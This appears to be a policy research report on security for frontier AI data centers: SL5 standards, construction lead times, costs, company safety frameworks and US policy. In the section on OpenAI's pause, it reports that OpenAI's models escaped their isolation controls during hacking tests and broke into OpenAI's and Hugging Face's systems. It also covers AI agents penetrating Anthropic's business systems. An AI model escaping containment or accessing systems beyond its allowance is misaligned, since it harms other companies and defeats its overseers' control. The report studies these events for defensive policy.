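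The draft also has buyers check important hardware components for tampering and counterfeits, for example with X-rays and electrical tests, and test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests mostly add expense. Delay is more likely to come from having fewer suppliers to choose from, when some parts already have waiting times of several years. Harris and Harris report that most substations contain Chinese-made components that could serve as back doors. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the small controllers that monitor servers, and an attacker could use these controllers to get into the servers.

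People disagree about how much control over the supply chain SL5 requires. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense was full control of every component, from the mine to installation. IAPS recommends that governments find out which components come from China and move their production to more trusted places. Thiergart thinks there is no time to bring the supply chain home, so other safeguards have to make up for parts that nobody can fully trust. The Task Force's draft follows her view and asks for a variety of suppliers only where that is feasible. A developer could therefore meet the draft's standard with some suspect parts in the building, while no campus could meet the official's this decade without a huge industrial program.

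The AI chips take the longest to change. A chip for a weight enclave has to keep the rest of the server out of its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, block unapproved code and resist physical tampering. Developers could do without some of these features by letting the chips run only fixed bundles of operations that engineers have checked for leaks. This requires less help from the manufacturer but complicates the developer's software.

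If chips with the needed security features are not yet available, the developer can still open on time with ordinary chips, accept weaker protection and install better ones later. Owners replace their chips every few years anyway, so the first opportunity might come at the next replacement. The building is not regularly replaced, so its walls have to suit chips that may not exist when the builder pours the concrete.

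### Published lead times and costs

The few published figures mostly describe how long preparation takes, and several are only rough judgments.

| Item | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Measures for SL4 | At least 1.5 to 2 years | An expert quoted by Harris and Harris |
| Some measures for SL5 | Possibly years | RAND |
| Security features in chips | Years | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Moving supply chains to the US or its allies | Years | Harris and Harris |
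| Government background checks | Months to years | AI Frontiers |
| Switching on SL5 after preparation | Up to 6 months (a goal) | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Extra time to build sealed, shielded halls | No public estimate | |

These lead times show how early someone has to start, not how long they delay a campus's opening. Chip features that take three years to develop do not delay a campus by three years, because the manufacturer can work on them while builders put up ordinary data centers. The financial models need the number of extra months a hardened hall takes to build, and that figure is missing.

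Nevo gives the only cost estimate for a complete facility in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national program. He expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars. An ordinary gigawatt campus already costs about $38 billion. Nevo doesn't say how large the secure facilities would be or whether his estimate includes the chips, so a developer can't use it to work out how much hardening would add.

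Current work may produce better numbers. The Task Force's engineers are building mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of them on the website of MATS, a research training program. MATS's page on the team, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, mentions designs that aim to keep costs down. If the team published how long the mock sites took to build, those figures would fill the largest gap in this debate.

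### Prepare the option or build it in

Nevo wants the US government to develop the tools for SL5 now and decide later whether to use them. Having that option, he writes, "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress." Agencies would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, including whether they could convert existing buildings. They would then fund small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. These sites would test the technology, train staff and provide emergency protection for models that turn out to need it after training. Full-scale facilities would come last. The government would own them and private partners would help run them, as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

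The Task Force's six-month limit for switching on SL5 serves the same aim. IST, which hosts the group, gives a range of three to six months on its page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. In 2024, RAND similarly advised organizations to complete one security level before paying for the next, but to start early on any advanced measures that take years if they might need several levels in quick succession.

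Harris and Harris argue that security "can't be bolted on later," and an AI security expert told them that moving from SL4 to SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new buildings. They say designers have to plan protection against leaked signals from the start, because it depends on things like the distance between ventilation ducts and sensitive equipment. IAPS makes the milder claim that developers sometimes have to build security in from the start.

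The two camps agree on more than these quotations suggest. The Task Force built its draft around features that can't be added late, and Harris and Harris want funding for experimental conversions of existing data centers, though they expect some to fail. They still disagree about what "prepare" has to include. Research, vetting systems and a few pilot sites would not require any commercial campus to change, but if preparing also includes walls, land and layouts, some builders have to spend money, and perhaps time, before anyone knows whether they will need SL5.

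### Whether the option survives without provision in today's campuses

Suppose a developer builds its current campuses without any provision for SL5, then decides in 2028 that it needs full protection. It could try to convert a working hall. Some of the work might fit into six months if the tools were ready. Staff could disconnect the network, install hardware that limits outgoing data, tighten the rules for running code and hire more guards. People who had already passed vetting could take over the sensitive jobs.

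The shell would be harder to convert. Crews would have to close every gap around pipes and cables, line the hall with shielding and rework the power supply, which they could hardly do around running servers. Power and cooling in an AI data center also depend on each other, so changing one often means changing the other. ASHRAE, the engineering society for heating and cooling, warns of costly retrofits where designers have not planned them as one system. While a gigawatt campus stood empty, its owner would lose about $2 billion in revenue a month at Carnegie's prices, and the developer would lose the use of its chips just when its models had become valuable enough to need SL5. Six months is not a believable schedule for this work, and if Harris and Harris are right about leaked signals, no amount of time would be enough.

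The developer could instead leave the old campus as it is and put up a new building. That would keep state-level protection possible, but construction would take 13 months at Abilene's pace or about 24 at the typical pace, plus any extra time for hardening.

Nevo's pilot sites would help with part of the problem. A developer that found its newest model to be dangerous or unusually valuable could carry the weights to a secure site on encrypted disks and delete the other copies. But the model would already have been exposed to theft throughout its training. Training runs regularly save checkpoints of the model so that they can restart after a failure. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), an analysis from an American think tank, points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A thief who took a late one would have most of what the secure site was meant to protect.

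A small site would also be poorly suited to automated research, the main use that the Task Force has in mind. An automated researcher needs chips to run the experiments it designs. The draft places these experiments outside the weight enclaves but inside the closed network, and every machine on that network must be in a Red Zone. The SCIF-type space therefore has to hold most of the research computing as well as the protected model. If the pilot site had only a tenth of the developer's research chips, the developer would have to choose between protecting the work and doing it at full speed.

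The option looks most realistic if a developer includes one suitable hall in a campus it is building anyway. The developer would leave room for fences and guarded approaches, build the shell as a continuous shielded barrier, and reserve space for power equipment and heavier racks. The racks, chips, vetted staff and strict rules could come later. If the hall were part of a later phase, the other halls could open on schedule. Suppose it were one of eight equal halls and hardening added a tenth to its construction cost, the same illustrative rate as before. The extra cost would be about $150 million, or 0.4 percent of the price of a gigawatt campus. The true premium could be several times higher and still be a small share of that price.

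The greater risk is that the builder follows the wrong specification. The Task Force has not decided how strong the shielding must be or how far apart the machines must stand, and there is no finished official standard to use instead. FAI found that common security standards were not written for AI training and, outside classified sites, rarely recommend enough protection against leaked signals. NIST has started work on this and published a first draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, describes the draft's recommendations as basic. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for data center security. A developer that breaks ground before this work is finished has to guess at the requirements,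 and the safest guess is the strictest version of them.

The final rules could also make conversion easier. The draft requires both a shielded hall and shielded racks, with the racks as a second layer. If tests showed that good racks were enough on their own, a crew could install them with the next generation of chips and leave the walls mostly as they are. Results from the mock data centers could therefore determine whether existing campuses can reach SL5.

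If the record for power at a single site keeps doubling every 10 months, the largest site in March 2028 will draw nearly three times as much power as today's largest. Developers will probably move their most valuable work to the newer sites, so it matters less that nobody can harden the campuses that are already finished. Protection matters most at the sites now being designed, where adding a provision for it also costs the least.

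### The 2028 deadline

The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by "2028/2029." OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, whom Thiergart and colleagues quote, wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation on its own, which would mean between early 2027 and early 2028.

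The option would be ready two months before OpenAI's date if it is finished at the start of 2028, but 21 months after that date if it is finished at the end of 2029. Switching it on could take another six months. IST expects that, without a special effort, developers will automate AI research before they reach SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart judged the work to be about three years late but still worth attempting.

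To have SL5 in force by March 2028, a developer would have to decide by about September 2027, with all the slow work already done. A new building started in January 2027 could open its first halls in February 2028 if it went up as fast as Abilene and hardening added no time. At the typical pace, it would open in January 2029. Chips are a tighter limit. Features that take years to develop will reach a data center by early 2028 only if manufacturers have been working on them for some time, and the Task Force still lists their availability as an open question. Full SL5 by OpenAI's date is therefore very unlikely, although a developer that started now could have a shielded hall with less secure chips by then.

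OpenAI's date is a goal, and research goals often slip. If an automated researcher arrived in 2030 instead, the Task Force's schedule would be early enough. But building a shielded hall too early only wastes some money, while a developer that builds one too late has to run its most valuable model in a building that a leading intelligence service can probably get into, or leave the model unused until a better building is ready.

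Leaving it unused could mean a far longer delay than any discussed so far. In the simple model of this trade-off, the break-even delay can never exceed the developer's lead, which is probably six to nine months. A developer that waited 21 months for full SL5 would lose its whole lead to a rival that kept working. A developer without a secure building in 2028 would do better to use whatever protection it can install in weeks, such as a closed network, a limit on outgoing data and a very short list of people with access.

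## What interviews and site inspections report

How much protection a developer could add within weeks depends on how good its security is today. Public evidence of current security comes mostly from people who have worked at AI developers, or who have broken into or toured similar sites. Harris and Harris gathered the largest collection of this evidence for their April 2025 study, which took a year and included more than 100 interviews. They spoke to researchers and executives at leading AI companies, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, special forces operators, and executives of firms that design and build data centers.

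### A visit to a working data center

In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data center that housed AI clusters for one of the large cloud companies. Former special forces operators and intelligence professionals came along to look for weaknesses. Harris and Harris also interviewed people in charge of security at other AI data centers.

Harris and Harris concluded that data centers tend to guard well against some threats and hardly at all against others. For instance, visitors often find it hard to photograph the server halls, but something else, which the report redacts, would be easy. Harris and Harris blame the lack of a common standard. Operators mostly follow the security terms in their customers' contracts, so protection varies with each customer's tolerance for risk. A developer that rents its halls could therefore get better protection by asking for it in the next contract.

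The visitors also found a way to disable the site, which had cost about $2 billion. One operator with experience of such missions thought the attack could cost less than $20,000. The site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The team found other weak points, some in parts with waiting times of several years. Harris and Harris withheld the methods. They estimated that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and simple add-ons would stop the cheapest versions of the attack.

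At Epoch AI's average construction cost, $2 billion buys about 50 megawatts of capacity, which would earn roughly $100 million a month at Carnegie's prices. Six months offline would therefore cost the owner about $600 million in revenue. At $300,000, the fix would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an outage by one in 2,000. An owner who knew about the attack would have had little reason to leave the site exposed. Probably nobody had thought of the attack, since Harris and Harris knew of no widely used security assessment that covered it.

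Data center operators told Harris and Harris that some components have no supplier outside China. Harris and Harris worry about delayed deliveries as well as back doors. They expect China to favor its own data centers when parts are scarce, so American orders would arrive later and later without any announcement. Relying on Chinese parts could therefore slow both the construction of American campuses and their repair after an attack.

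### Weaknesses inside the companies

A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about two flaws in the company's systems. One could give users access to the weights of its most valuable model. The other, in his judgment, would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected. He said managers and security staff were told about both flaws but left them unfixed for months, and he didn't know whether OpenAI had fixed them since. OpenAI told TIME that it was unclear what the claims referred to and that they appeared outdated (Perrigo, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but if the flaws existed, engineers could have fixed them without changing any buildings.

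In an earlier investigation that ended in early 2024, insiders told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. A former defense official with long counterintelligence experience thought China had almost certainly penetrated all the frontier developers severely. Perrigo reports that Harris and Harris also learned of an attack on a top American technology company's AI data center in which intruders stole intellectual property. He doesn't say whether the intruders took weights.

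These claims would matter most to the choice between speed and protection, but they are the hardest to check. None comes with a company name, a date or a model name. Some rest on suspicion. For example, one researcher described a running joke that their lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because spies were probably watching everything it did.

### Why companies leave weaknesses open

Harris and Harris think most executives underestimate what a state's spies can do. A former OpenAI researcher disagreed, guessing that the company's leaders knowingly accept the risk. Harris and Harris included his guess in a footnote, warning that not everyone shares it. Other former insiders blamed a culture that has long put speed ahead of security. A former cyber operative thought the companies had plenty of money and clever people, but no expertise in this kind of security and no interest in paying for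 it.

IAPS relies instead on the economic point that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. If executives underestimate the threat, regular briefings from intelligence agencies, which Harris and Harris recommend, would help. If executives already understand the risk and accept it, briefings will change little, and the government would have to use rules or payments. The interviews can't show which is the case, because the researcher was only guessing at his leaders' motives. IAPS's argument is a safer basis for policy because it applies even to well-informed executives with good intentions.

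Harris and Harris consider falling behind China equally bad whether the cause is theft or security rules that hold back American researchers. They therefore want developers, perhaps with government subsidies, to build tools that make it easier to work in a highly secure environment, and they think prototypes could be ready within a year.

### Estimates of present security

IAPS consulted 21 experts in computer and hardware security and concluded that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It thinks current AI chips are probably poorly defended against attackers who read the signals the chips leak. Independent researchers have trouble testing this because manufacturers keep the designs secret. IAPS also notes that foreign hackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a developer that copied government practice could still have its model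 weights stolen.

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, while some seemed to be much lower. Most developers therefore still lacked security that should stop their own employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Some still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which a hardened campus doesn't protect, though she expected companies to confine weights to data centers over time.

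The expert quoted by Harris and Harris thought SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years. On that estimate, a developer that began when Thiergart spoke would have finished between November 2026 and May 2027 at the earliest, so even the fastest developers have probably only just reached SL4, if at all.

Known breaches are a weak check on these estimates because most AI companies don't have to report break-ins. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant one in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wants companies and governments to share reports of incidents and near misses, which would give both a better idea of the threat.

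### Two incidents in October 2026

In October 2026, Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US government's DOGE office, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and office technology. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day.

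The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds from Anthropic's side that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software directly and failed. This suggests Anthropic protected its own systems better than the products it bought from others. Alex Stamos, who reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Washington Post's request, thought the startup had found a significant problem. He said every company struggles with outside software, but Anthropic could have managed it better.

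Both companies have an interest in how people see the episode. Cathedral sells security tools, and Anthropic, which wants customers to trust it, accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of the test. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. A real spy would have continued, and outsiders can't tell whether that spy could have reached the weights. The internal messages alone might have revealed training methods.

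The other incident took place at OpenAI, where staff found an audio recorder on September 30, hidden in a conference room and plugged into the back of a television. The company then installed a camera, which filmed one of its engineers checking behind the television (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9, and prosecutors charged the engineer with trying to intercept conversations. In the complaint, prosecutors didn't explain what the engineer wanted the recordings for or mention a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

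A recorder in a meeting room threatens algorithmic secrets much more than weights. The room had no camera when someone planted the recorder, but footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room about six times in September without permission to use it. Better monitoring of a few sensitive rooms might have caught this earlier and would have taken almost no time from research.

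### How reliable these accounts are

Most of Harris and Harris's witnesses are anonymous, and much of what they said about attacks is blacked out. Both precautions are reasonable, since the witnesses could lose their careers and the details could help an attacker. But a reader can't judge how much any of them knew, or whether two alarming statements came from the same person. Harris and Harris say that an unredacted version circulated in the White House, so some officials have had more information.

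The witnesses are not a representative sample either. Former special forces operators and state hackers are good at finding ways in, but less able to judge how often a real attacker would succeed against a site whose defenders respond. People who left a company over its security are more willing to talk than those who stayed and improved it. The published findings describe only one visit in detail, and it took place seven months before the first NVIDIA chips reached Abilene. Harris and Harris told TIME that OpenAI's Stargate sites were probably vulnerable to the same attacks, but they don't describe inspecting one.

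They also have policies to promote. Their company advises the US government on AI security, and they want the government to fund secure data centers and actively disrupt Chinese AI projects, though they stop short of endorsing a national superintelligence project. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, Jeremie Harris said that officials who had dealt with China saw no prospect of a deal under current conditions. Nathan Labenz, the host, accepted the findings but thought the long list of weaknesses was a reason to avoid a national project and try to rebuild trust with China.

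IAPS and Thiergart broadly agree with Harris and Harris about the state of security, but the three accounts are not independent, because the field is small and its members read and advise each other. Asher Brass Gershovich, for instance, co-wrote the IAPS study and led RAND's work on protecting algorithmic secrets. Thiergart leads an effort to build the protection that she says is missing. Their agreement is still some evidence, because OpenAI, in its published reply, called the claims about its flaws outdated but did not say that it could keep out a leading state.

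The best-supported finding is about sabotage, because it comes from an inspection and the site's own head of security supplied the repair time. But an attacker who can wreck a building cheaply can't necessarily copy the model weights stored there. Harris and Harris argue that sabotage can lead to theft, because a developer whose secure site has been disabled must either stop work or move the model to a less protected site, where spies can steal it. They accept that this holds only during a race. Their argument also assumes that the developer has no second secure site and would rather risk a likely theft than pause. It is a good reason to build spare capacity and protect equipment, but it isn't evidence that anyone could steal weights for $20,000.

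### Fixes that cost almost no time

Some of the reported weaknesses would take much longer to fix than others. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the type of work involved.

| Weakness | Remedy | Effect on a campus's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap attack that disables a site | Add-ons for a few hundred thousand dollars | Almost none |
| Software flaws that expose weights | Repairs by the developer's engineers | None |
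| Weights on researchers' laptops | Keeping all copies in data centers | None |
| Outside software connected to internal systems | Fewer permissions, closer monitoring | None |
| Unwatched meeting rooms | Cameras and searches | None |
| Signals leaking from servers | Shielding and more space between servers and walls | Unknown |
| Parts made only in China | New suppliers elsewhere | Possibly years, if required before opening |

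Some of the remedies for the first five weaknesses would slow employees a little, but none would delay a campus's opening, so a developer can't blame the race to build for leaving those weaknesses open. On leaked signals, the interviews contain only a warning about existing buildings. Harris and Harris know of several teams studying whether a retrofit could bring a working data center up to the necessary standard, and the teams' preliminary finding is that it couldn't. Edouard Harris told TIME that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" for this reason.

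The interviews make a high chance of theft without protection more believable, but they don't provide a probability for the break-even formula. The quick fixes should come first because they reduce the delay that the slower ones can justify. In the earlier example with an 8-month lead, cutting the chance of theft from 90 to 10 percent justified a delay of up to 5.2 months if a quarter of the lead survived a theft. If quick fixes alone lowered the chance to 70 percent, the remaining work would justify a delay of at most 3.9 months. A developer that builds the shielded hall but leaves the easy routes open would accept the delay and gain little protection, since a spy could still take the weights through an employee's account.

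## What companies and governments have chosen

The interviews suggest that developers leave weaknesses open even when they are cheap to fix, but most of the interviewees are anonymous, so their claims are harder to check than written policies. The leading developers publish frameworks that explain how they will protect their models as the models become more capable, and some record every change and the reason for it. Government orders and laws provide a similar record.

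### What five developers promise

In the policies compared here, none of the five developers in the table has promised to keep out a leading intelligence service. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) both mention SL4, but only as a level that the whole industry should reach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not name any attacker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including Meta and xAI. The table's entries for Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions of their policies.

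| Developer | Strongest protection it names | When it applies | Link to competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Roughly SL4, as advice to the industry | Models that can stand in for top weapons scientists or automate research | Will not commit to it alone |
| Google DeepMind | SL4 | Models that can do the work of any of its AI research teams | Wants the whole field to adopt it |
| OpenAI | Ordinary business security standards | Its frontier models | May adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a risky model |
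| Meta | Protection as far as is "commercially practicable" | Models at its highest risk level | Counts only harm that its own model uniquely enables |
| xAI | Enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing | Its Grok models | None attached |

A promise of this kind is the minimum a company agrees to be held to, and its actual protection may be better. Google DeepMind says its security may commonly exceed the levels it recommends. Anthropic removes details from its public plans to avoid helping thieves.

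Company frameworks also affect the law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that they served as a foundation for frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union. If developers exclude state attackers from their frameworks, lawmakers who borrow from those frameworks may exclude them too.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for stopping at SL4

Google DeepMind (2025) first attached security levels to dangerous capabilities in February 2025. In April 2026 it strengthened the level for models that could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. That level is now "SL2+", which adds measures to SL2 against insiders and well-funded attackers without state backing. The level is SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 only for a model that can fully automate AI research at about the cost of human teams.

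Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it thinks higher security is probably not worth "the resulting costs to innovation" because defenders will have automated tools too. For models that speed up research, it expects most of the gain to come from many models working together inside the company's own systems, so a thief who took only the weights would miss much of it. Google DeepMind uses this argument for a large residual lead to justify a lower level of protection. At full automation, it no longer finds the argument persuasive and recommends exceptional security even at a substantial cost.

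Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels, but for each one it also allows the company to judge its security adequate because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that test, they could all stay at the level they started from, and none would have to be the first to pay for more security.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the stricter SL2+ but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to anyone else. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each security level but not the concrete measures RAND listed, so a developer could call its security "SL4" without those measures. Google DeepMind's framework first mentions better data center security among the measures for SL4, so a builder who followed it step by step would have no stated reason to change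 a building until a model could already replace the company's researchers.

### How Anthropic withdrew a promise

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic has since narrowed that commitment twice.

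Anthropic made the first change in May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3. ASL-3 is its set of protections for models that could help amateurs make biological or chemical weapons. The security half was meant to make models "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. Anthropic had already excluded employees working for a highly sophisticated state from the threats ASL-3 had to protect against. It now also excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision.

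Anthropic reasoned that biological attacks become more likely when many people can use a model without its safeguards, and that this would more probably come from a jailbreak of the public version than from theft. It also thought few employees could steal the weights. This reasoning is sound for terrorism, but it doesn't address a rival state that wants the model for itself. Going through an employee would be one of the easiest ways for such a state to get it.

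The second change was a complete rewrite of the policy in February 2026. Anthropic split it into plans it expects to carry out whatever others do and recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It makes the collective-action argument that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence. An unofficial summary of the announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives as a further reason that RAND had judged robust protection against states impossible without help from the national security agencies.

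Security of roughly SL4 is now among the recommendations. For models that automate research, Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects and keep central records of all critical AI development. AI systems would search those records for signs of theft or sabotage. Both measures are useful, but neither commits the company to a level of protection.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defense of the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both can be true, since people had relied on commitments that the text had always allowed Anthropic to drop.

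### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models. Anthropic puts a model in this category if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of progress.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay development for as long as it needs to contain the risk, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a larger lead justifies a longer delay. But the condition counts American competitors too, so a single American company close behind would release Anthropic from the promise even if Anthropic were nine months ahead of every Chinese developer. The promise also doesn't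 define a "significant" lead in months.

If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at this level have contained their risks, it will delay until it can match them. The weakest of the three commitments applies when a single competitor adopts a better protection at a reasonable cost. For example, if Google finished a shielded hall next year and showed that it was affordable, Anthropic would make a serious effort to catch up but would not necessarily slow down to do so.

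Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. Outsiders cannot enforce this or predict when the company would pause.

### A trial of working under extreme security

Since the rewrite, Anthropic has published dated goals and graded itself on them. One of these goals is close to an experiment on speed versus protection. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of targets the company has met or changed, records the outcome.

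In February 2026, Anthropic proposed a small mock research environment with isolated networks, limited remote connections and matching physical security. Staff would do typical work in it to measure how much productivity they lost. In April the company set a deadline of May 15 for an inventory of the parts it would need and a first estimate of costs and timelines. On May 5 it moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same people could work on ordinary security hardening across the company.

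The quick fixes deserved to come first. In May, Anthropic (2026) also wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October, Anthropic had built a prototype and considered the goal broadly met. It had looked at which systems would take longest to change and had begun adding some of the necessary controls to its working systems. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests it now thinks at least part of the idea is practical. But most of the effort went into measuring lost productivity, and the company set aside the physical controls "in favor of other work."

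Anthropic can therefore learn something from the trial about how much strict rules slow research, but very little about how long a protected building takes to construct. The public update gives no figure for either. Policymakers still have to guess at the lost productivity, which at least one developer has probably estimated.

In October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centers, explaining that these mattered more now that it was building its own. The goals are part of a list of improvements, and the company aims to finish a strong majority of them by July 2027. In the same document, Anthropic says its systems could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. On that schedule, the company could have its most valuable model several months before it finished the physical security work, and could be keeping that model in data centers designed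 before the goals existed.

### The delay OpenAI accepted

OpenAI says less about theft than Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It bases its security program on ISO 27001 and SOC 2, a standard and an audit that many ordinary software companies also use. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, and limits what can leave the machines that run models. Its only statement about buildings is that access controls and inspections protect the sites.

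OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At "High," the company must have safeguards before it releases a model, and at "Critical" it must have them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted at the time, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. The clause covers safeguards in general, but it makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on what other companies do, as the other two frameworks do for their companies.

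In the summer of 2026, the gap at the Critical level became a practical problem for OpenAI. During internal tests of hacking ability, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks.

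*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which models practice tasks and receive scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, where it remained in mid-August. Engineers separated risky work from the internet and other internal networks, and removed access that staff and software did not constantly need. New monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research."

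Here OpenAI, a leading developer, acted alone in choosing protection over speed in the middle of the race. Two weeks is shorter than most of the delays that were worthwhile in the break-even model with an 8-month lead. Fewer privileges and tighter network limits hinder a spy as well as an escaping model, so OpenAI probably gained some protection against theft too.

But the pause was a response to an attack on another company by OpenAI's own models, not to a foreign intelligence service. Everyone knew about that attack, whereas a theft of weights can stay hidden. The fixes were also mostly software, which engineers could start on immediately. A company that discovers its walls are too thin can't thicken them in two weeks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's later overview from November, is organized around containing models, testing their behavior and preventing misuse.

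### The fastest builds

xAI set the best-known record for speed. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips, announced in October 2024 that xAI had built the first phase of its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days, and had begun training 19 days after the first rack arrived. The company saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory. The following summer, SemiAnalysis reported that Meta was putting chips in lightweight, tent-like halls with prefabricated power and cooling units and no backup diesel generators.

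Neither account connects the speed to weaker protection against theft. Meta visibly gave up backup power, which affects reliability. xAI says it aims to stop thieves who lack state backing, which is a modest goal, but Google DeepMind aims to stop much the same attackers for models that raise the risk of misuse. So these public promises don't show that the fastest builders protect their weights less than others.

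Both methods would still make protection against state theft harder to add. A converted factory already has its walls, floor and drains, so the developer would have to retrofit any shielding. A fabric hall can't serve as the continuous, soundproofed barrier that the draft SL5 standard requires, but it is cheap to replace. A developer could lose little time by using fabric halls for customer traffic and older models while it builds one solid hall for its most important weights.

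Speed is a high priority for developers when they ask governments for help with construction. Anthropic estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that the United States needed at least 50 gigawatts of electric capacity for AI by 2028, and that training a single frontier model would take a 5-gigawatt data center that year. It expected a gigawatt site to take up to two years to build, so developers would need their permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid, however, typically takes four to six years. The main recommendations in the paper's summary cover permits, federal land, power lines, equipment and workers, but not protection of the finished sites. The paper does warn about back doors in Chinese electrical equipment.

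### American policy since January 2025

For about six months, the US government offered developers faster construction if they met security conditions. President Biden's order of January 14, 2025, opened federal land to large AI data centers and required the developers who leased it to meet security requirements, pay for construction and supply clean power. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thought the security requirements were too weak to stop America's adversaries, that the order did too little about permits, and that builders would need natural gas in the short term. It asked the new administration to address all three problems in a single order.

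President Trump revoked the January order on July 23, 2025. The order that replaced it speeds up federal permits for data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of demand, offers them federal land and allows for loans, grants and tax incentives. It does not require developers to protect against theft in order to receive this help. The administration adopted IFP's requests on permits and gas but dropped the requirement that developers give something in return.

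The AI Action Plan, which the White House released the same day, does call for data centers that can resist the most capable state attackers. It recommends that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and NIST write standards for them, but only for sites that serve the military and intelligence services. In December 2025, Congress directed the Pentagon through the annual defense act to draw up physical and digital security requirements for the AI it buys.

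| Measure | Speed | Protection | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of January 2025 | Federal land, quicker approvals | Conditions on developers who lease the land | Developers |
| Order of July 2025 | Quicker permits, federal land | No condition on theft | Developers, with possible federal support |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Quicker permits | Standards for military and intelligence sites | Government, for its own sites |
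| Defense act, December 2025 | None | Requirements for AI that the Pentagon buys | Contractors first, then the Pentagon through prices |

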